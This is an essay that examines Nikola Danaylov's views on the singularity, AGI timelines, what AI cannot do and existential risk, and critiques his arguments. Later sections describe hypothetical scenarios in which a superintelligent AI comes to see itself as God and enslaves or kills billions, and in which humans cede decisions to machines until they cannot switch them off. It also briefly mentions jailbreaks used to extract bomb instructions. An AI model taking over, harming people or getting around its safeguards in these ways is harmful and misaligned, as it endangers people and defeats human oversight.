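# Nikola Danaylov's views on AGI, the singularity and existential risk

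## Who is Nikola Danaylov, and why did he turn against the singularity he once believed in?

Nikola Danaylov is a Bulgarian-born writer, speaker and podcast host who lives in Toronto. Since 2009 he has run Singularity Weblog, a site about artificial intelligence and the human future, and its podcast Singularity.FM, originally called Singularity 1 on 1. According to his biography on the site, he has done more than 300 interviews, with guests such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. He began as an enthusiast and wrote a manifesto for the overthrow of death, but he now calls the belief he held then a religion.

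For years Danaylov signed many of his posts "Socrates". In a 2026 interview, Philosophy Portal's *The Technological Singularity as Story*, he says fellow conscripts in the Bulgarian army gave him the name as an insult because he asked too many questions. He moved to Canada in 1998, according to an early profile on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo, and took degrees in politics and philosophy. In his master's thesis, on armed drones, he argued that the wars of the 2000s were new because machines were making increasingly automated decisions about who lives and who dies, whereas many political scientists at the time saw a clash of civilisations. He graduated into the financial crisis of 2008, sent out more than 300 résumés and got one interview. Singularity Hub, a technology blog, never answered his application to write for it, so he taught himself enough HTML to build his own site.

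He has also written two books. The self-published *Conversations with the Future* (2017) is a 502-page collection of dialogues with other thinkers, and is better evidence of their opinions than of his. In the online book *ReWriting the Human Story*, he writes in his own voice, treating science, capitalism, politics and AI as stories people tell and arguing that people who change their story change their future.

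### The singularity and the six epochs

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast or strange to foresee. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea one of its best-known forms. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he describes a change as great as the one that separates humans from other animals, and "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

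Four other terms come up constantly in this debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. The artist and theorist Vita-More (1983), in *The Transhumanist Manifesto*, put the position in medical terms: ageing is a disease, and people need to enhance their bodies and brains. (Danaylov's own manifesto, which came much later, has almost the same title.)

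Kurzweil's version of the singularity won Danaylov over. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil collected graphs showing exponential improvement in computing power, storage and other technologies, and projected them forward. According to an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he expected the curve to turn vertical in 2045. He also placed the graphs within a history of the cosmos in six epochs. The first has only physics and chemistry, and biology, brains and technology follow in turn. In the fifth, human and machine intelligence merge, and in the sixth the merged intelligence spreads outward until the universe "wakes up". Danaylov pictures this process ending with giant computers that surround the stars and draw off their energy until no unthinking matter remains.

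The first four epochs describe things that have happened, and the last two are forecasts. The scheme also has a direction, which Vinge's description lacks. Vinge thinks nobody can see past the singularity, while Kurzweil has a fairly definite idea of what comes after it.

### From the dilemma to the manifesto

Danaylov read Kurzweil around 2006, at about the same time as Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, a science fiction novel about the singularity. He told Philosophy Portal that they are basically the same book, one with graphs and the other with characters. Kurzweil's graphs impressed him, but he says the novel made them real to him, and afterwards he felt unable to work on anything else. In *The Hammer of AI* (2026), he says the belief gave him purpose, a community, an explanation of the world and a hope of living forever.

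He had doubts, though. His first blog post, *Welcome to Singularity Blog* (2009), opens by asking whether technology will replace biology and closes by asking whether "we" will survive our technology. The following September he turned the first question into a poem, *Hamlet's Transhumanist Dilemma* (2010), modelled on Hamlet's "To be, or not to be". In the poem, he weighs running DNA on old biological hardware, with sickness and death, against moving to binary code and living forever. Danaylov calls this a choice "between humanity and immortality", then admits he cannot say what humanity is. It might be a soul, a genome or a pattern. He ends by wondering why he fears losing something he cannot identify.

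Less than three months later he had an answer. *A Transhumanist Manifesto* (Danaylov, 2010) begins by adapting Rousseau to say that intelligence wants to be free but is everywhere in chains. The chains are biological. Bodies die, memories fail, and people learn, travel and communicate slowly.

In Part I, Danaylov addresses the worry in the poem. He argues that being human is a process each person redefines, with no fixed essence, and that biology is one stage of it, so someone who leaves it behind gives up nothing essential. In Part II he argues for leaving biology behind. He says biological evolution is slow, blind and dangerous, while technological evolution is fast and "better by design", so humans should take charge of their own evolution. He adds that consciousness depends on intelligence and not on the brain, which would allow a mind to run on some other material. In Part III he concludes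 that embodied intelligence is a prisoner and that digital intelligence is free, perhaps infinitely so.

He then sets conditions because, he argues, not all change is progress. A mind in silicon must have the same moral standing as a mind in flesh, provided the material does not affect how it functions or whether it is conscious. Intelligence must include empathy, humour and love, and it must minimise suffering, even that of less intelligent beings. Next, he issues a call to arms that follows the end of the *Communist Manifesto* almost line by line, with transhumanists in place of workers and "only biology to lose".

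Danaylov asserts that consciousness does not need a brain but gives no reason for it. The promise of immortality depends on this claim, because if an upload is not conscious, nobody has escaped death. The condition about moral standing cannot make up for the missing support, since it covers only how to treat digital minds if they exist and gives nobody a reason to become one.

In Part II, Danaylov also writes that evolution is a journey that will probably never reach an ultimate point, which is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's views. Many years later, he based his case against the sixth epoch on that idea. But he completely reversed his view of the body. In 2010 he saw embodiment as a prison, and in 2026 he wants to defend the "embodied, mortal, emotional" intelligence of living things.

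### Dating the change of mind

Danaylov wrote in May 2026 that it took him almost a decade to notice that his belief was structured like a religion, and that he left the religion "years ago". Counting from 2006, he would have noticed this in about 2015, but his posts fit that date only loosely.

He had met the argument much earlier. In *Jaron Lanier* (2011), the post for a podcast episode that May, he says that he thought of inviting Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, after watching videos in which Lanier called the singularity a new religion for geeks. It did not convert him. That summer he attended Singularity University, a Silicon Valley training organisation with Kurzweil as its chancellor, and the Indiegogo profile, which dates from after the course, describes him as a "singularitarian" whose religion is science. (The line plays on Thomas Paine, so perhaps one should not lean on it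 too hard.)

Danaylov credits another guest, the science fiction writer Karl Schroeder, with first weakening his belief in the singularity. Schroeder told him to treat it as one camera lens among several, which was useful but distorted things in its own way and was worth taking off now and then. Danaylov told Philosophy Portal that he was a "one model kind of person" until that conversation. His guesses about when it took place range from ten to fourteen years before 2026.

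His first long public attack, published on 29 November 2015, was on Singularity University. Writing as Socrates (2015), he based *The Emperor Has No Clothes* on a talk he had given to a Singularity University meetup in the Netherlands. He accused the organisation of creating scarcity to sell abundance, and compared it to the Catholic Church, with volunteers working at the edges while money and control flow to the centre. He still believed in the singularity, and when Singularity University said that it was not really about the singularity, he demanded to know what could matter more. In the same talk he expected capitalism to die, probably within his audience's lifetime, "before or around the singularity".

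In March 2016, he reissued his two early texts in their original order. *Hamlet's Transhumanist Dilemma* (2016) went up on the 1st, and *A Transhumanist Manifesto* (Socrates, 2016) followed ten days later with small changes. He now described intelligence without emotional intelligence as dangerous as well as meaningless, and he added a "perhaps" to the promise to transcend time and space. He kept the call for a revolution against death. Whatever he had noticed by 2015 had not yet led him to withdraw the manifesto.

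He broadened his criticism in *Technology is NOT Enough!*, dated 14 October 2016, where he wrote that trusting science and technology to save the world is almost the same as saying "Jesus will save you!" He argued that humanity already had the means to feed and house everyone, yet about 800 million people were going hungry, so a shortage of technology could not explain the hunger.

On 14 January 2018 he returned to Singularity University, whose slogan was "Be Exponential". In *On Singularity University and the Danger of Being Exponential* (2018), he observed that the Black Death was exponential too. He argued that technology is a means, and that praising its speed leaves out what it is for. He later condensed this distinction into the motto that technology is the How and never the What or the Why. In the same essay he calls technology a magnifying mirror, which reflects and amplifies the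 people who use it.

Even then he did not disown the manifesto. In June 2018 he proudly reposted an interview about it with Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, under the title *Transhumanist Manifesto Inspires WIRED Article on Transhumanism* (2018). Ito found the line about having only biology to lose "a little scary". He reports in *The responsibility of immortality* that Danaylov, when pressed, said the text was old and his position had become more subtle. Two years later Danaylov was blunter, at least in the subtitle of *Nikola Danaylov on 2030 Beyond the Film* (2020), "We Need Ethics and Commitment, Not Transhumanism".

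Danaylov turned against the singularity in stages. He seems to have lost faith in the movement's institutions by late 2015 and in technology as a saviour by late 2016, but to have kept some affection for the manifesto until at least 2018.

His formal retraction came later still, in *Transhumanist Manifestos and Dilemmas* (May 2024), where he writes that he is almost back where he began, with Hamlet. He argues that manifestos leave no room for doubt and inspire action without much introspection. He also considers them dangerously naïve and utopian, because people who are ready to use violence to clear away the old world must eventually build something, and the world is never as simple as their programme. He concedes that a dilemma gives poor guidance, but thinks it truthfully reflects how little anyone knows.

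Danaylov withdraws only his certainty about the manifesto's claims, and leaves open whether they were false. He does not revisit its premises one by one, and he does not now say that death is acceptable or that a mind in silicon would matter less than a biological one.

### The singularity as a religion

Danaylov (2026) makes the full case against his old belief in *NOT Logic, BIOLogic*, an essay from August of that year. He starts with Karl Marx, who believed that history was headed for communism. Danaylov is less interested in whether Marx was wrong than in the effects of believing him. People who think the future is guaranteed treat anyone who resists it as an obstacle to remove rather than an opponent to persuade. He sees the same pattern in Silicon Valley, where exponential growth takes the place of class struggle and the singularity takes the place of communism. He argues that people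 who believe the singularity is inevitable lose their sense of choice, and that the belief also relieves those who build the technology of responsibility, since nobody can blame them for something that was coming anyway.

Danaylov accepts that the computing curves are real, and he says Kurzweil has checked his predictions against the data for longer than most critics have paid attention. In the July post *The Singularity Is a Story, Not a Prison* (2026), he calls Kurzweil a genius and a humble man. But he objects that a trend in the price of computation does not show that the cosmos is heading for universal mind, and he calls that part of the story "creationism in scientific clothing".

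He uses "creationism" to mean the claim that humans are special and that the universe was arranged with us in mind. Copernicus and Darwin removed us from that special position. Danaylov argues that Kurzweil's six epochs restore it, because they make human intelligence the means by which dead matter becomes a thinking universe. They also offer the same rewards as heaven, immortality and abundance.

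Danaylov counters the six epochs with the work of the evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who described evolution as a branching bush with no top. On this view, humans are no more failed machines than bacteria are failed humans. The usual reply is that intelligence keeps winning and silicon is simply the next branch. Danaylov calls this survivorship bias, because the path to any surviving branch can look like a ladder in hindsight.

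The comparison with Marx is also personal for Danaylov, who grew up in Bulgaria and was 13 or 14 when the Iron Curtain fell. His school textbooks presented a communist future as inevitable, and the police enforced that view. He also concluded from those years that technology did not decide what kind of society people lived in, because steel mills, railways and radio served socialism in the East, democracy in the West, and fascism.

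Others share Danaylov's view that there is a religion here. Sherbert (2024), in a doctoral dissertation at York University, argues that transhumanism is Christian ideology surviving in secular form. Many transhumanists reject the charge. According to the Oxford Martin School essay, they see themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment whose philosophy rests on reason and evidence, and most are atheists.

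### What the argument establishes

A forecast can resemble a religious belief and still come true. People once prayed for deliverance from smallpox, which vaccination later provided. Danaylov concedes that "two claims can share a shape without sharing a fate", and says he does not conclude from Marx's error that Kurzweil is also wrong.

The first argument that still holds after the concession is that the graphs don't establish the sixth epoch. They measure how much computation a given sum of money buys, so a reader can accept all of them and still see no reason to think that the universe has a destination. This argument seems right, and it is the strongest part of the essay.

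The claim about inevitability is harder to assess because Danaylov describes two different effects. One is passivity. He told Philosophy Portal that if technology were unstoppable, we might as well drink beer and watch Netflix. The other is zeal, the readiness to push opponents aside. He has better historical evidence for zeal, since Marx's followers were hardly passive, and neither was Danaylov in 2010, when he called on transhumanists to unite. He also attacks inevitability as an excuse for builders. It is a bad excuse even if AGI is certain to arrive, because each company would still choose how carefully to build it and whom to consult.

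The creationism charge is weaker, because Danaylov makes the label fit by leaving the creator out of his definition. Creationists believe that someone intended the universe for us. But a species could turn out to matter enormously to the future of the cosmos by accident, and the prediction that it will is a factual claim that may be true or false.

Gould's image of evolution as a bush counts against the idea that evolution was always climbing towards us or towards machines. But a forecast of superintelligence needs only one branch on which people build it, and engineers, unlike natural selection, have goals. The Bulgarian example supports Danaylov on politics, because it shows that the same machines can serve very different regimes. It gives him little help against the claim that nobody can stop the technology itself, since regimes that agreed on almost nothing else all built the steel mills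 and the railways.

The comparison with religion barely affects Vinge's version of the singularity, which includes no heaven or exalted place for humanity, only machines that outthink people and a future nobody can foresee. The history of religion can't tell us whether such machines are possible.

Danaylov then calls for a "neo-Romanticism" to answer the AI revolution as the Romantics answered the Enlightenment, and he gives it a battle cry. He answers the objection that this is one more prophecy by saying that he is not predicting the neo-Romantics: "I am recruiting them." So he isn't claiming that the movement is inevitable, but he comes close to writing a manifesto again, which is somewhat ironic because he had explained two years earlier why he distrusts them.

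Danaylov admits that he profits from doubting Kurzweil as he once profited from quoting him. He built a podcast and "half a life" on Kurzweil's story, and his reputation now rests on scepticism. He tells readers to discount what he says accordingly and to check the biology for themselves. That discount should apply to his testimony, such as his account of when and why he changed his mind, which the reissued manifesto helps correct. Readers can judge his arguments without trusting him, because the arguments do not depend on his motives.

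## Does he expect AGI, and what does he think it cannot do?

Danaylov disputes Kurzweil's account of where the universe is heading, but he seems to expect machines to match human intelligence and then surpass it. In *Chapter 11* (Danaylov, 2021), the AI chapter of his online book, he writes that experts disagree about when AI will equal human intelligence but that most of them think it eventually will. He then adds his own view that "there is no reason why AI will stop there". Neither statement gives a date.

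Five years of interviewing experts had left him less convinced that the singularity would happen, according to the hosts of the podcast Review the Future, whose synopsis he posted in *Nikola Danaylov on Review the Future Podcast* (2015). That fits with the later chapter, because someone can expect AGI and still doubt that change will run out of control once AGI exists.

### Why he gives no date

Danaylov does not appear to have published a date or a probability for AGI. In *Futurists Don't Have Crystal Balls. They Have Mirrors* (2026), he calls specific dates a red flag in a futurist and invites readers to send him any dated prediction he has ever sold. The closest he has come to one may be his 2015 forecast of the death of capitalism, which sets only a loose deadline and assumes that the singularity is coming.

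One of his reasons is forecasters' poor record. He recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wanted medical schools to stop training radiologists because he expected AI to outperform them within five years. A decade later, radiology is short of staff. He also cites the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who tracked 28,000 expert forecasts and found the average expert about as accurate as a chimpanzee throwing darts.

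His other reason is that predictions change the future. In his 2021 keynote *How to Be a Futurist*, he contrasts the weather, which a forecast doesn't affect, with the price of oil. If a program could predict tomorrow's oil price perfectly, traders would act on the prediction and the price would move. He thinks the same is true of politics and revolutions. He therefore treats the future as something people make, and he told Philosophy Portal that he has never tried to predict it.

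This is a good argument against certainty, but it doesn't rule out probabilities. A forecast that AGI is close might bring it closer by attracting investment, or delay it by alarming governments, and a forecaster can allow for both. People can choose whether to build AGI but not whether a particular design will work. Danaylov half accepts this. In the same keynote he advises futurists to develop timelines because, he says, being too early is sometimes worse than being a little late. In 2026 he compares his habit of changing his mind in public to what Tetlock calls calibration. But forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time, and nobody can check that for someone who gives no percentages.

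Others in the field have been much less reticent. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Google's AI leaders signalled in August that AGI was within reach, and that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has said we are "in the foothills of the singularity". A month later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the AI critic Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given no evidence and no definitions. People in such disputes may agree about what the model can do and differ only over whether to call it AGI, so a date from Danaylov would mean little without a definition.

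### The Tarifi announcement

In December 2025, after interviewing Jad Tarifi, the chief executive of Integral AI, Danaylov came the closest he has come to saying that AGI was here. In *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?* (2025), he writes that he heard "a credible claim that AGI may have just arrived", or at least its foundation, and that he couldn't stop saying "Wow". He calls the announcement a serious and technically grounded break with the strategy of simply making language models bigger.

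Most of the post summarises Tarifi's claims that the system compresses knowledge into concepts, generates its own training data and keeps learning without forgetting. Integral AI made similar claims in a press release, where Tarifi called the model "AGI-capable". Danaylov vouches for the credibility of the claim but does not endorse it. He leaves readers to decide whether the system is the beginning of AGI or a new stage in the race towards it.

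The word "Breaking:" has since been removed from the front of the headline, though the index of Singularity Weblog still showed it in July 2026. Five months after the post, Danaylov warned event planners against futurists who say that last week's technology changes everything, though he had come fairly close to doing that himself. The post is still useful evidence of his views, because someone who thought AGI impossible, or generations away, would not have found the claim credible.

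### Complicated and complex problems

He thinks AI can solve only some kinds of problem. Writing as Socrates (2026), in *The AI Paradox*, he separates complicated problems from complex ones. He counts protein folding, fusion and orbital mechanics as complicated, because they may be enormously hard but can be solved with enough data and computing power. Raising a child, running a country and ending a war are complex, and he calls such problems "only livable". Twelve days later, in *There Is No Formula* (2026), he went further and wrote that complex problems cannot be solved at all.

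In his essay on the "hammer" of AI, Danaylov argues that AI can't resolve the Israeli-Palestinian conflict because there is no dataset for grief or metric for justice. He says it also can't tell people whether to leave a marriage or have a child, because it "cannot weigh what only you can live with".

He supports the distinction with an analogy from physics. A formula gives the positions of two orbiting bodies at any time, but no such general formula exists for three. Danaylov reasons that a human situation, with its emotional, financial and moral variables, must be much harder to compute. But engineers can compute an answer without a formula. They work out a spacecraft's path between the Earth and the Moon in small steps, accurately enough to land it. The analogy therefore undercuts his distinction, because he lists orbital mechanics among the computable problems, and it often involves three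 or more bodies. A better analogy for human affairs would have been the way small errors grow over time, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict.

The complex problems on his list also don't have much in common. One is being in love, which nobody can do on someone else's behalf, so a machine's failure to do it reveals nothing about machines. Another is ending a war, which outsiders do help with. An AI mediator could be better or worse than a human one at finding terms that both sides would accept, but neither could calculate the just settlement for people who disagree about justice. Danaylov makes this point well in *We Don’t Need More. We Need Better* (2026), and he seems right that even the most powerful intelligence "cannot erase moral disagreement".

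By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics. These results don't count against his distinction, because mathematics belongs with the problems he had already said would yield to computation, and for which he had called AI "genuinely transformative" in May. A better test would use one of the problems he calls complex, such as raising children, and ask whether families who followed an AI's advice did better, in their own judgment, than families who relied on friends and professionals. If they did, Danaylov could reply that the parents still had to live through it themselves. That is true, but the result would still show that AI can help a great deal with complex problems, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that formulas are simply wrong for them.

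His example of the "why" has a similar problem. He writes that an AI will tell you how to build a bomb if you use the right jailbreak (a prompt that gets around its safeguards), but that it has "no answer worth the name" if you ask whether you should. Yet a user needs the jailbreak only because the model would otherwise refuse, and models can usually explain their refusals, so they can answer the second question too. Danaylov must mean that the answer isn't really the model's own, which he argues separately.

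### Borrowed context and the case of Stanislav Petrov

Danaylov uses "context" to mean the sense of what matters and why. In *Content is NOT King, Context Is!* (2024), he illustrates it with a hand sign that means "fine" in one country and is an insult in Brazil, and with an experiment by the writer Rob Walker in which stories gave worthless objects value. Walker bought about 200 second-hand objects for a couple of hundred dollars, had authors write a story about each, and sold them for $8,000.

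He argues that AI has any amount of content but has to get its context from people. He says users supply context in their prompts, and developers supply it through reinforcement learning, rewarding the outputs they want so that the model produces more of them. He told Philosophy Portal that people get their context from evolution and from the stories they live by, and that nobody can separate signal from noise without a definition of signal.

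He has stated the claim with varying confidence. Singularity Weblog's *Nikola Danaylov Keynote at VSIM 25* lists "only humans can create context" among the lessons of a 2025 talk. By July 2026 he was saying that machines can't supply context "at least so far". In August he wrote that machines borrow it from living beings, so he no longer limited it to humans. The 2025 version is hard to reconcile with his charge of creationism against Kurzweil, because it also makes humans special.

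In the August essay, Danaylov illustrates the claim with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov asked what story would explain only five missiles, since a real first strike would involve hundreds, and concluded that it was a false alarm. Danaylov writes that the system had "flawless data and no context" and that Petrov supplied the context.

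The data were flawed. There were no missiles, and the usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected off high clouds for launches. Petrov's reasoning was also fairly easy to state. Engineers could have programmed the system to treat a five-missile attack as suspicious, and a present-day language model could make the same argument. Danaylov would presumably say that the model had borrowed the argument from us. But Petrov also had to learn from other people how nuclear wars were expected to start, and it's hard to see why borrowed knowledge should count as context for him but not for a machine.

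The contrast between logic and story, which Danaylov takes from the story scientist Angus Fletcher, doesn't make the argument sound. Fletcher holds that neurons work with cause, character and what happens next, while computers work with syllogisms. That describes a traditional logic program reasonably well, but language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, much of it stories, rather than from a programmed list of syllogisms.

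Choosing an aim is different from seeing what matters to an aim already chosen. DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess and the goal of winning. AlphaZero then learned which positions were worth having by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. AI agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, do something similar when they decide which leads to follow. A system looking for a mathematical proof also has to recognise a promising idea among many useless ones. These cases count against Danaylov's broader claim, that machines have no idea what their data mean until people tell them. His narrower claim, about choosing aims, is unaffected because people still chose the game, the task and the theorem.

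### Ability, authority and the wager

"AI cannot decide what matters" could mean that machines lack the ability or that the decision isn't theirs to make, and Danaylov uses both senses. He is describing an ability when he calls AI's failure to address the why the "defining limit of the technology". But when he says that only you can live with the choice to leave your marriage, his point is that the decision belongs to you, however wise the adviser. He also told Philosophy Portal that we will be in trouble the moment we lose control of the context, which suggests he thinks machines could take control of it.

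The claim about authority is the stronger of the two. No benchmark result could refute it, and it explains why the Petrov story is worth telling, since a person was in a position to doubt the machine and willing to do so. But it needs a moral argument for why people should keep the power to decide. The observation that AI borrows its values doesn't provide one, because children also borrow most of their values, and adults eventually let them run their own lives.

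Danaylov offers what he calls a falsifiable wager. He says a machine will stop being our tool and become a separate branch on the evolutionary bush on the day it "decides for itself what matters and why", without borrowing anything from living beings. He is betting on what would follow if this happened, not that it won't happen, and he sets no deadline. Strictly, he would lose only if a machine decided what matters in this way and remained a tool.

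The condition is also nearly impossible to meet. Any model trained on human writing has borrowed far more than an ounce. Even agents that developed in a simulated world without human text would owe something to the people who designed that world. No human would meet it either, since Danaylov himself says that people inherit their context from evolution and stories.

A looser version would be testable. Suppose researchers had a complete record of a system's training and instructions, and found it pursuing an aim that nobody had given it, rewarded or asked for. If it kept to that aim across unrelated tasks, even when this reduced its reward, and could explain why the aim mattered more than the one its users had set, that would be good evidence that it was deciding for itself what matters. This would hold even if it had learned the language of its explanation from people. Solving a famous open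 problem is not such evidence, because mathematicians had already decided that the problem was important.

### Cory's objection

In 2021, Caitlin Cory made the best-documented complaint about Danaylov's view of AI, which is that he expected too much of it. Cory was writing for Mind Matters, a site published by the Discovery Institute, a think tank best known for promoting intelligent design. *Peering Into the Future with Nikola Danaylov* (2021) introduced him as an optimist about technology, although he had been attacking the idea that technology will save us for about five years. In a later Mind Matters article, *Danaylov*, Cory quoted his line about AI not stopping at the human level and called it a "fatal error".

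Cory said that AI runs only on algorithms, lacks creativity, understanding and subjective experience, and achieves things only within narrow areas. Cory also cited sceptical experts, including the computer scientist Michael I. Jordan, who said that at the cognitive level machines were "merely imitating human intelligence".

Later progress supports Danaylov on narrowness and creativity. The same general-purpose models now write software, hold conversations and do original mathematics, including a proof that had eluded mathematicians for decades, which is creative by any ordinary standard. Running on algorithms hasn't prevented AI from doing any of this. Cory may still be right about subjective experience, which these results don't test. But a machine could presumably outperform people without it, so this was always a weak objection to Danaylov's forecast.

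Danaylov's reputation has meanwhile moved the other way, and some of what he says about borrowed context sounds like Jordan's remark about imitation. But he has not withdrawn the 2021 forecast, and in March 2026 he titled a post *The Skills That Will Matter When AI Can Do Almost Everything*. The post advises people to develop skills that AI cannot replicate, so he evidently still expects some to be left. His scepticism is mostly about whether greater ability will give people better aims. Cory, who praised him for treating technology as a means and not an end, agreed with him about that in 2021.

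## Does he think AI could destroy humanity?

Danaylov thinks it could. In the summer of 2021 he twice said that humans could go extinct and that AI could play a part, and he does not appear to have retracted this. But he insists that people are the source of the danger, and he has accused those who warn about AI of misunderstanding or misrepresenting the problem.

### The lists of 2012

Danaylov first set out these fears in *Top 10 Reasons We Should Fear The Singularity* (May 2012), when he still believed in the singularity. The list collects what he took to be the most popular reasons, so it is poor evidence of what he himself feared. The first is extinction through killer robots, runaway nanotechnology or home-made weapons, and the second is enslavement by machines. The third is a "Giga War" that kills billions, either between humans and AIs or, as the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted,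 between human factions. Economic collapse comes next, because robots would make plenty of goods but leave most people without wages to buy them. The later reasons include an all-knowing AI that rules us for our own good, the loss of human identity through merging with machines, the destruction of nature, the decay of digital records, and fear of change.

Three months later he published an opposing list, *Top 10 Reasons We Should NOT Fear The Singularity* (2012). Its reasons include immortality, freedom from biology, utopia, abundance, and travel through space and time. Several entries recast an earlier fear as a benefit. In May he listed the fear that robots would cut our last tie to nature, and in August the hope that the singularity would end global warming and bring back extinct species. He also recast mass unemployment as an escape from jobs that people hate.

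Computronium is ninth on both Danaylov's list of fears and his list of hopes. It is matter rearranged into the best possible computer, such as the giant ones around stars in his picture of the sixth epoch. Its builders would dismantle the planets for material, and uploaded minds would live inside the result. He uses the same paragraphs in both lists, including the quotation from *Accelerando*, and doesn't explain why the same event is both a fear and a hope. Presumably it depends on whether an uploaded mind would still be one of us, in which case people would inherit the solar system instead of being used as building material.

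He ends by comparing the singularity to flying, which is dangerous for people who don't know what they are doing and fairly safe for people who do. He grants that many of the fears are legitimate, but concludes that we should fear "ignorance and lack of preparation". The comparison is imperfect because aviation became safe partly through investigators studying crashes and engineers fixing their causes, and nobody would be left to investigate an extinction. Still, he has kept to this conclusion. According to the index of Singularity Weblog, a much later post, *Ignorance Is the Greatest Evil*, argues that ignorance combined with certainty and power does more harm than malice.

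According to Mind Matters (2021), Danaylov also sympathises in his 2017 book with people who fear the singularity, before giving them reasons not to. When Danaylov (2015) reissued the list of fears as an infographic, he opened with warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. He asked why some of the world's greatest minds and best entrepreneurs saw AI as one of the greatest threats, and six years later he gave a rather unflattering answer.

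### Technology as a mirror

Danaylov develops his image of technology as a magnifying mirror in *Technology Reveals Who We Are, Not The Future*, a keynote he gave for a corporate client and posted in July 2021. He says that trying to solve our problems by fixing the technology is like polishing the mirror because you dislike your face.

His example from AI is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay became racist and sexist within 12 hours, and Microsoft shut it down after 16. Danaylov infers that the trouble with AI lies in the "I" and not the "A", because the intelligence is ours and the artificial part is only "the icing on the cake". He concludes that everyone who warns of an existential threat from AI has misunderstood the issue or is misrepresenting it, and he quotes a proverb about a sheep that spends its life fearing the wolf and is eaten by the shepherd. He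 also thinks that fearing a godlike AI and hoping one will save us are both convenient, because they let people avoid responsibility for what they are already doing.

Danaylov's view rests on a general theory that all the major existential challenges are "without exception" the same problem, in which technological power outruns the wisdom to use it. His list includes climate change, nuclear weapons, species extinction, plastic pollution and pandemics, but not AI. The theory fits nuclear weapons very well but not pandemics, because the Black Death killed people who had far too little technology, and in the same talk he praises the scientists who produced a COVID-19 vaccine in ten months.

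Tay also supports his argument less well than he suggests. It did reflect the Twitter users who fed it abuse. But Microsoft's engineers did not want a racist chatbot, and they could have prevented one by changing how Tay learned from strangers, which is the sort of polishing he dismisses. Danaylov partly admits this problem when he says that the mirror "brings its own biases" and always has unforeseen consequences. If so, the AI needs attention as well as the people it reflects.

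The proverb has a similar weakness, since a flock can face both a dangerous shepherd and a wolf. Later in the keynote, Danaylov himself allows for the wolf when he includes a "nuclear or AI Gigawar" and the extinction of the entire human race among the futures he considers possible. In 2012, he had reported both war and extinction as other people's fears.

### The AI story

Three weeks later Danaylov posted "The AI Story", the chapter in which he predicts that AI will not stop at the human level. He writes that how such an AI would treat us depends on who makes it. An AI from a military laboratory would probably sort people into allies and enemies, and a commercial one would see customers and products. One from an open-source community might see parents, friends or fellow coders. He thinks the military and commercial kinds are the most likely, given who is paying for the research.

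In Danaylov's worst case, the AI comes to believe it is the pinnacle of evolution and, in effect, God. He calls this belief "AI-ism" and compares it to humanism, which he says people use to justify killing 73 billion animals and 1.3 trillion aquatic creatures every year. The AI could use AI-ism in the same way to justify enslaving and killing billions of humans.

He also describes a slower route to disaster, taken from Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski feared that people would hand more and more decisions to machines because machines made better ones, until switching them off would be suicide. Danaylov says we are already this dependent, because billions would die if every machine invented since the Industrial Revolution stopped. That is probably true, but Kaczynski was worried about who makes the decisions, and people can depend on machines, such as a city's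 water pumps, that don't make decisions for them.

Danaylov traces the danger to humans in both the keynote and the chapter, where he writes that the dangers of AI and of humanity come from the same place, "our story". The two texts are consistent if he meant in the keynote only that an AI would inherit its faults from us. But in the keynote he also said that the greatest threat to humanity is humanity and "not some alien or artificial intelligence", whereas in the chapter an AI does the killing, for reasons of its own. Even if humans were partly to blame for such an AI, it would still be a threat that had to be dealt with. Anyone who repeated the August warning about AI-ism would also be open to the accusation he had made in July.

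His advice differs too. In the keynote he wants people to improve themselves, while in the chapter he says the most crucial task in creating AI is to give it the right story about its purpose and its place in the universe. He told Philosophy Portal in 2026 that he is "often contradictory", but that doesn't settle which text to believe. The chapter seems the better guide because it accounts for his own forecast that AI will surpass us, and a machine that outthinks people and acts on its own conclusions does more than reflect them.

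In a Mind Matters response to the chapter, Caitlin Cory, the Discovery Institute writer who thought Danaylov expected too much of AI, also asked how humanity could get AI's origin story right when it can't agree on its own. Cory pointed to experts who dispute Darwinian evolution. The example is weak, since few biologists doubt that humans evolved, and a dispute about the distant past need not stop engineers from knowing how they built a machine. But Danaylov also means a purpose by "story", and people certainly disagree about purposes. He has said that no amount of intelligence can remove moral disagreement, so he needs to explain who gets to write the AI's story, which he doesn't do in the chapter.

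Cory thought totalitarian rulers armed with AI were a much more likely danger than AI overlords, and cited China's use of facial recognition. Cory offered this as a correction, but it is very close to what Danaylov had meant by the shepherd.

### Capability and risk

In April 2026, writing as Socrates in "The AI Paradox", he argued that AI's capability and its risk are "the same variable, seen from different angles". A model that can cure more diseases can also design more weapons, and an agent that can book your travel can drain your bank account. He added that the people who govern these systems have brains that evolved to track small tribes and visible predators. He concluded that people should stop treating benefits and harms as separate curves, but not that they should stop building AI.

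This is right about what a system could do in the wrong hands. How often it does harm also depends on other things, as his old comparison with flying shows. Airliners are far more capable than the aircraft of the 1920s and also far safer per journey. But a crashing airliner kills more people than a crashing biplane, so capability does raise the worst case, which is what matters for extinction. His claim holds up well if it is read as being about the worst case.

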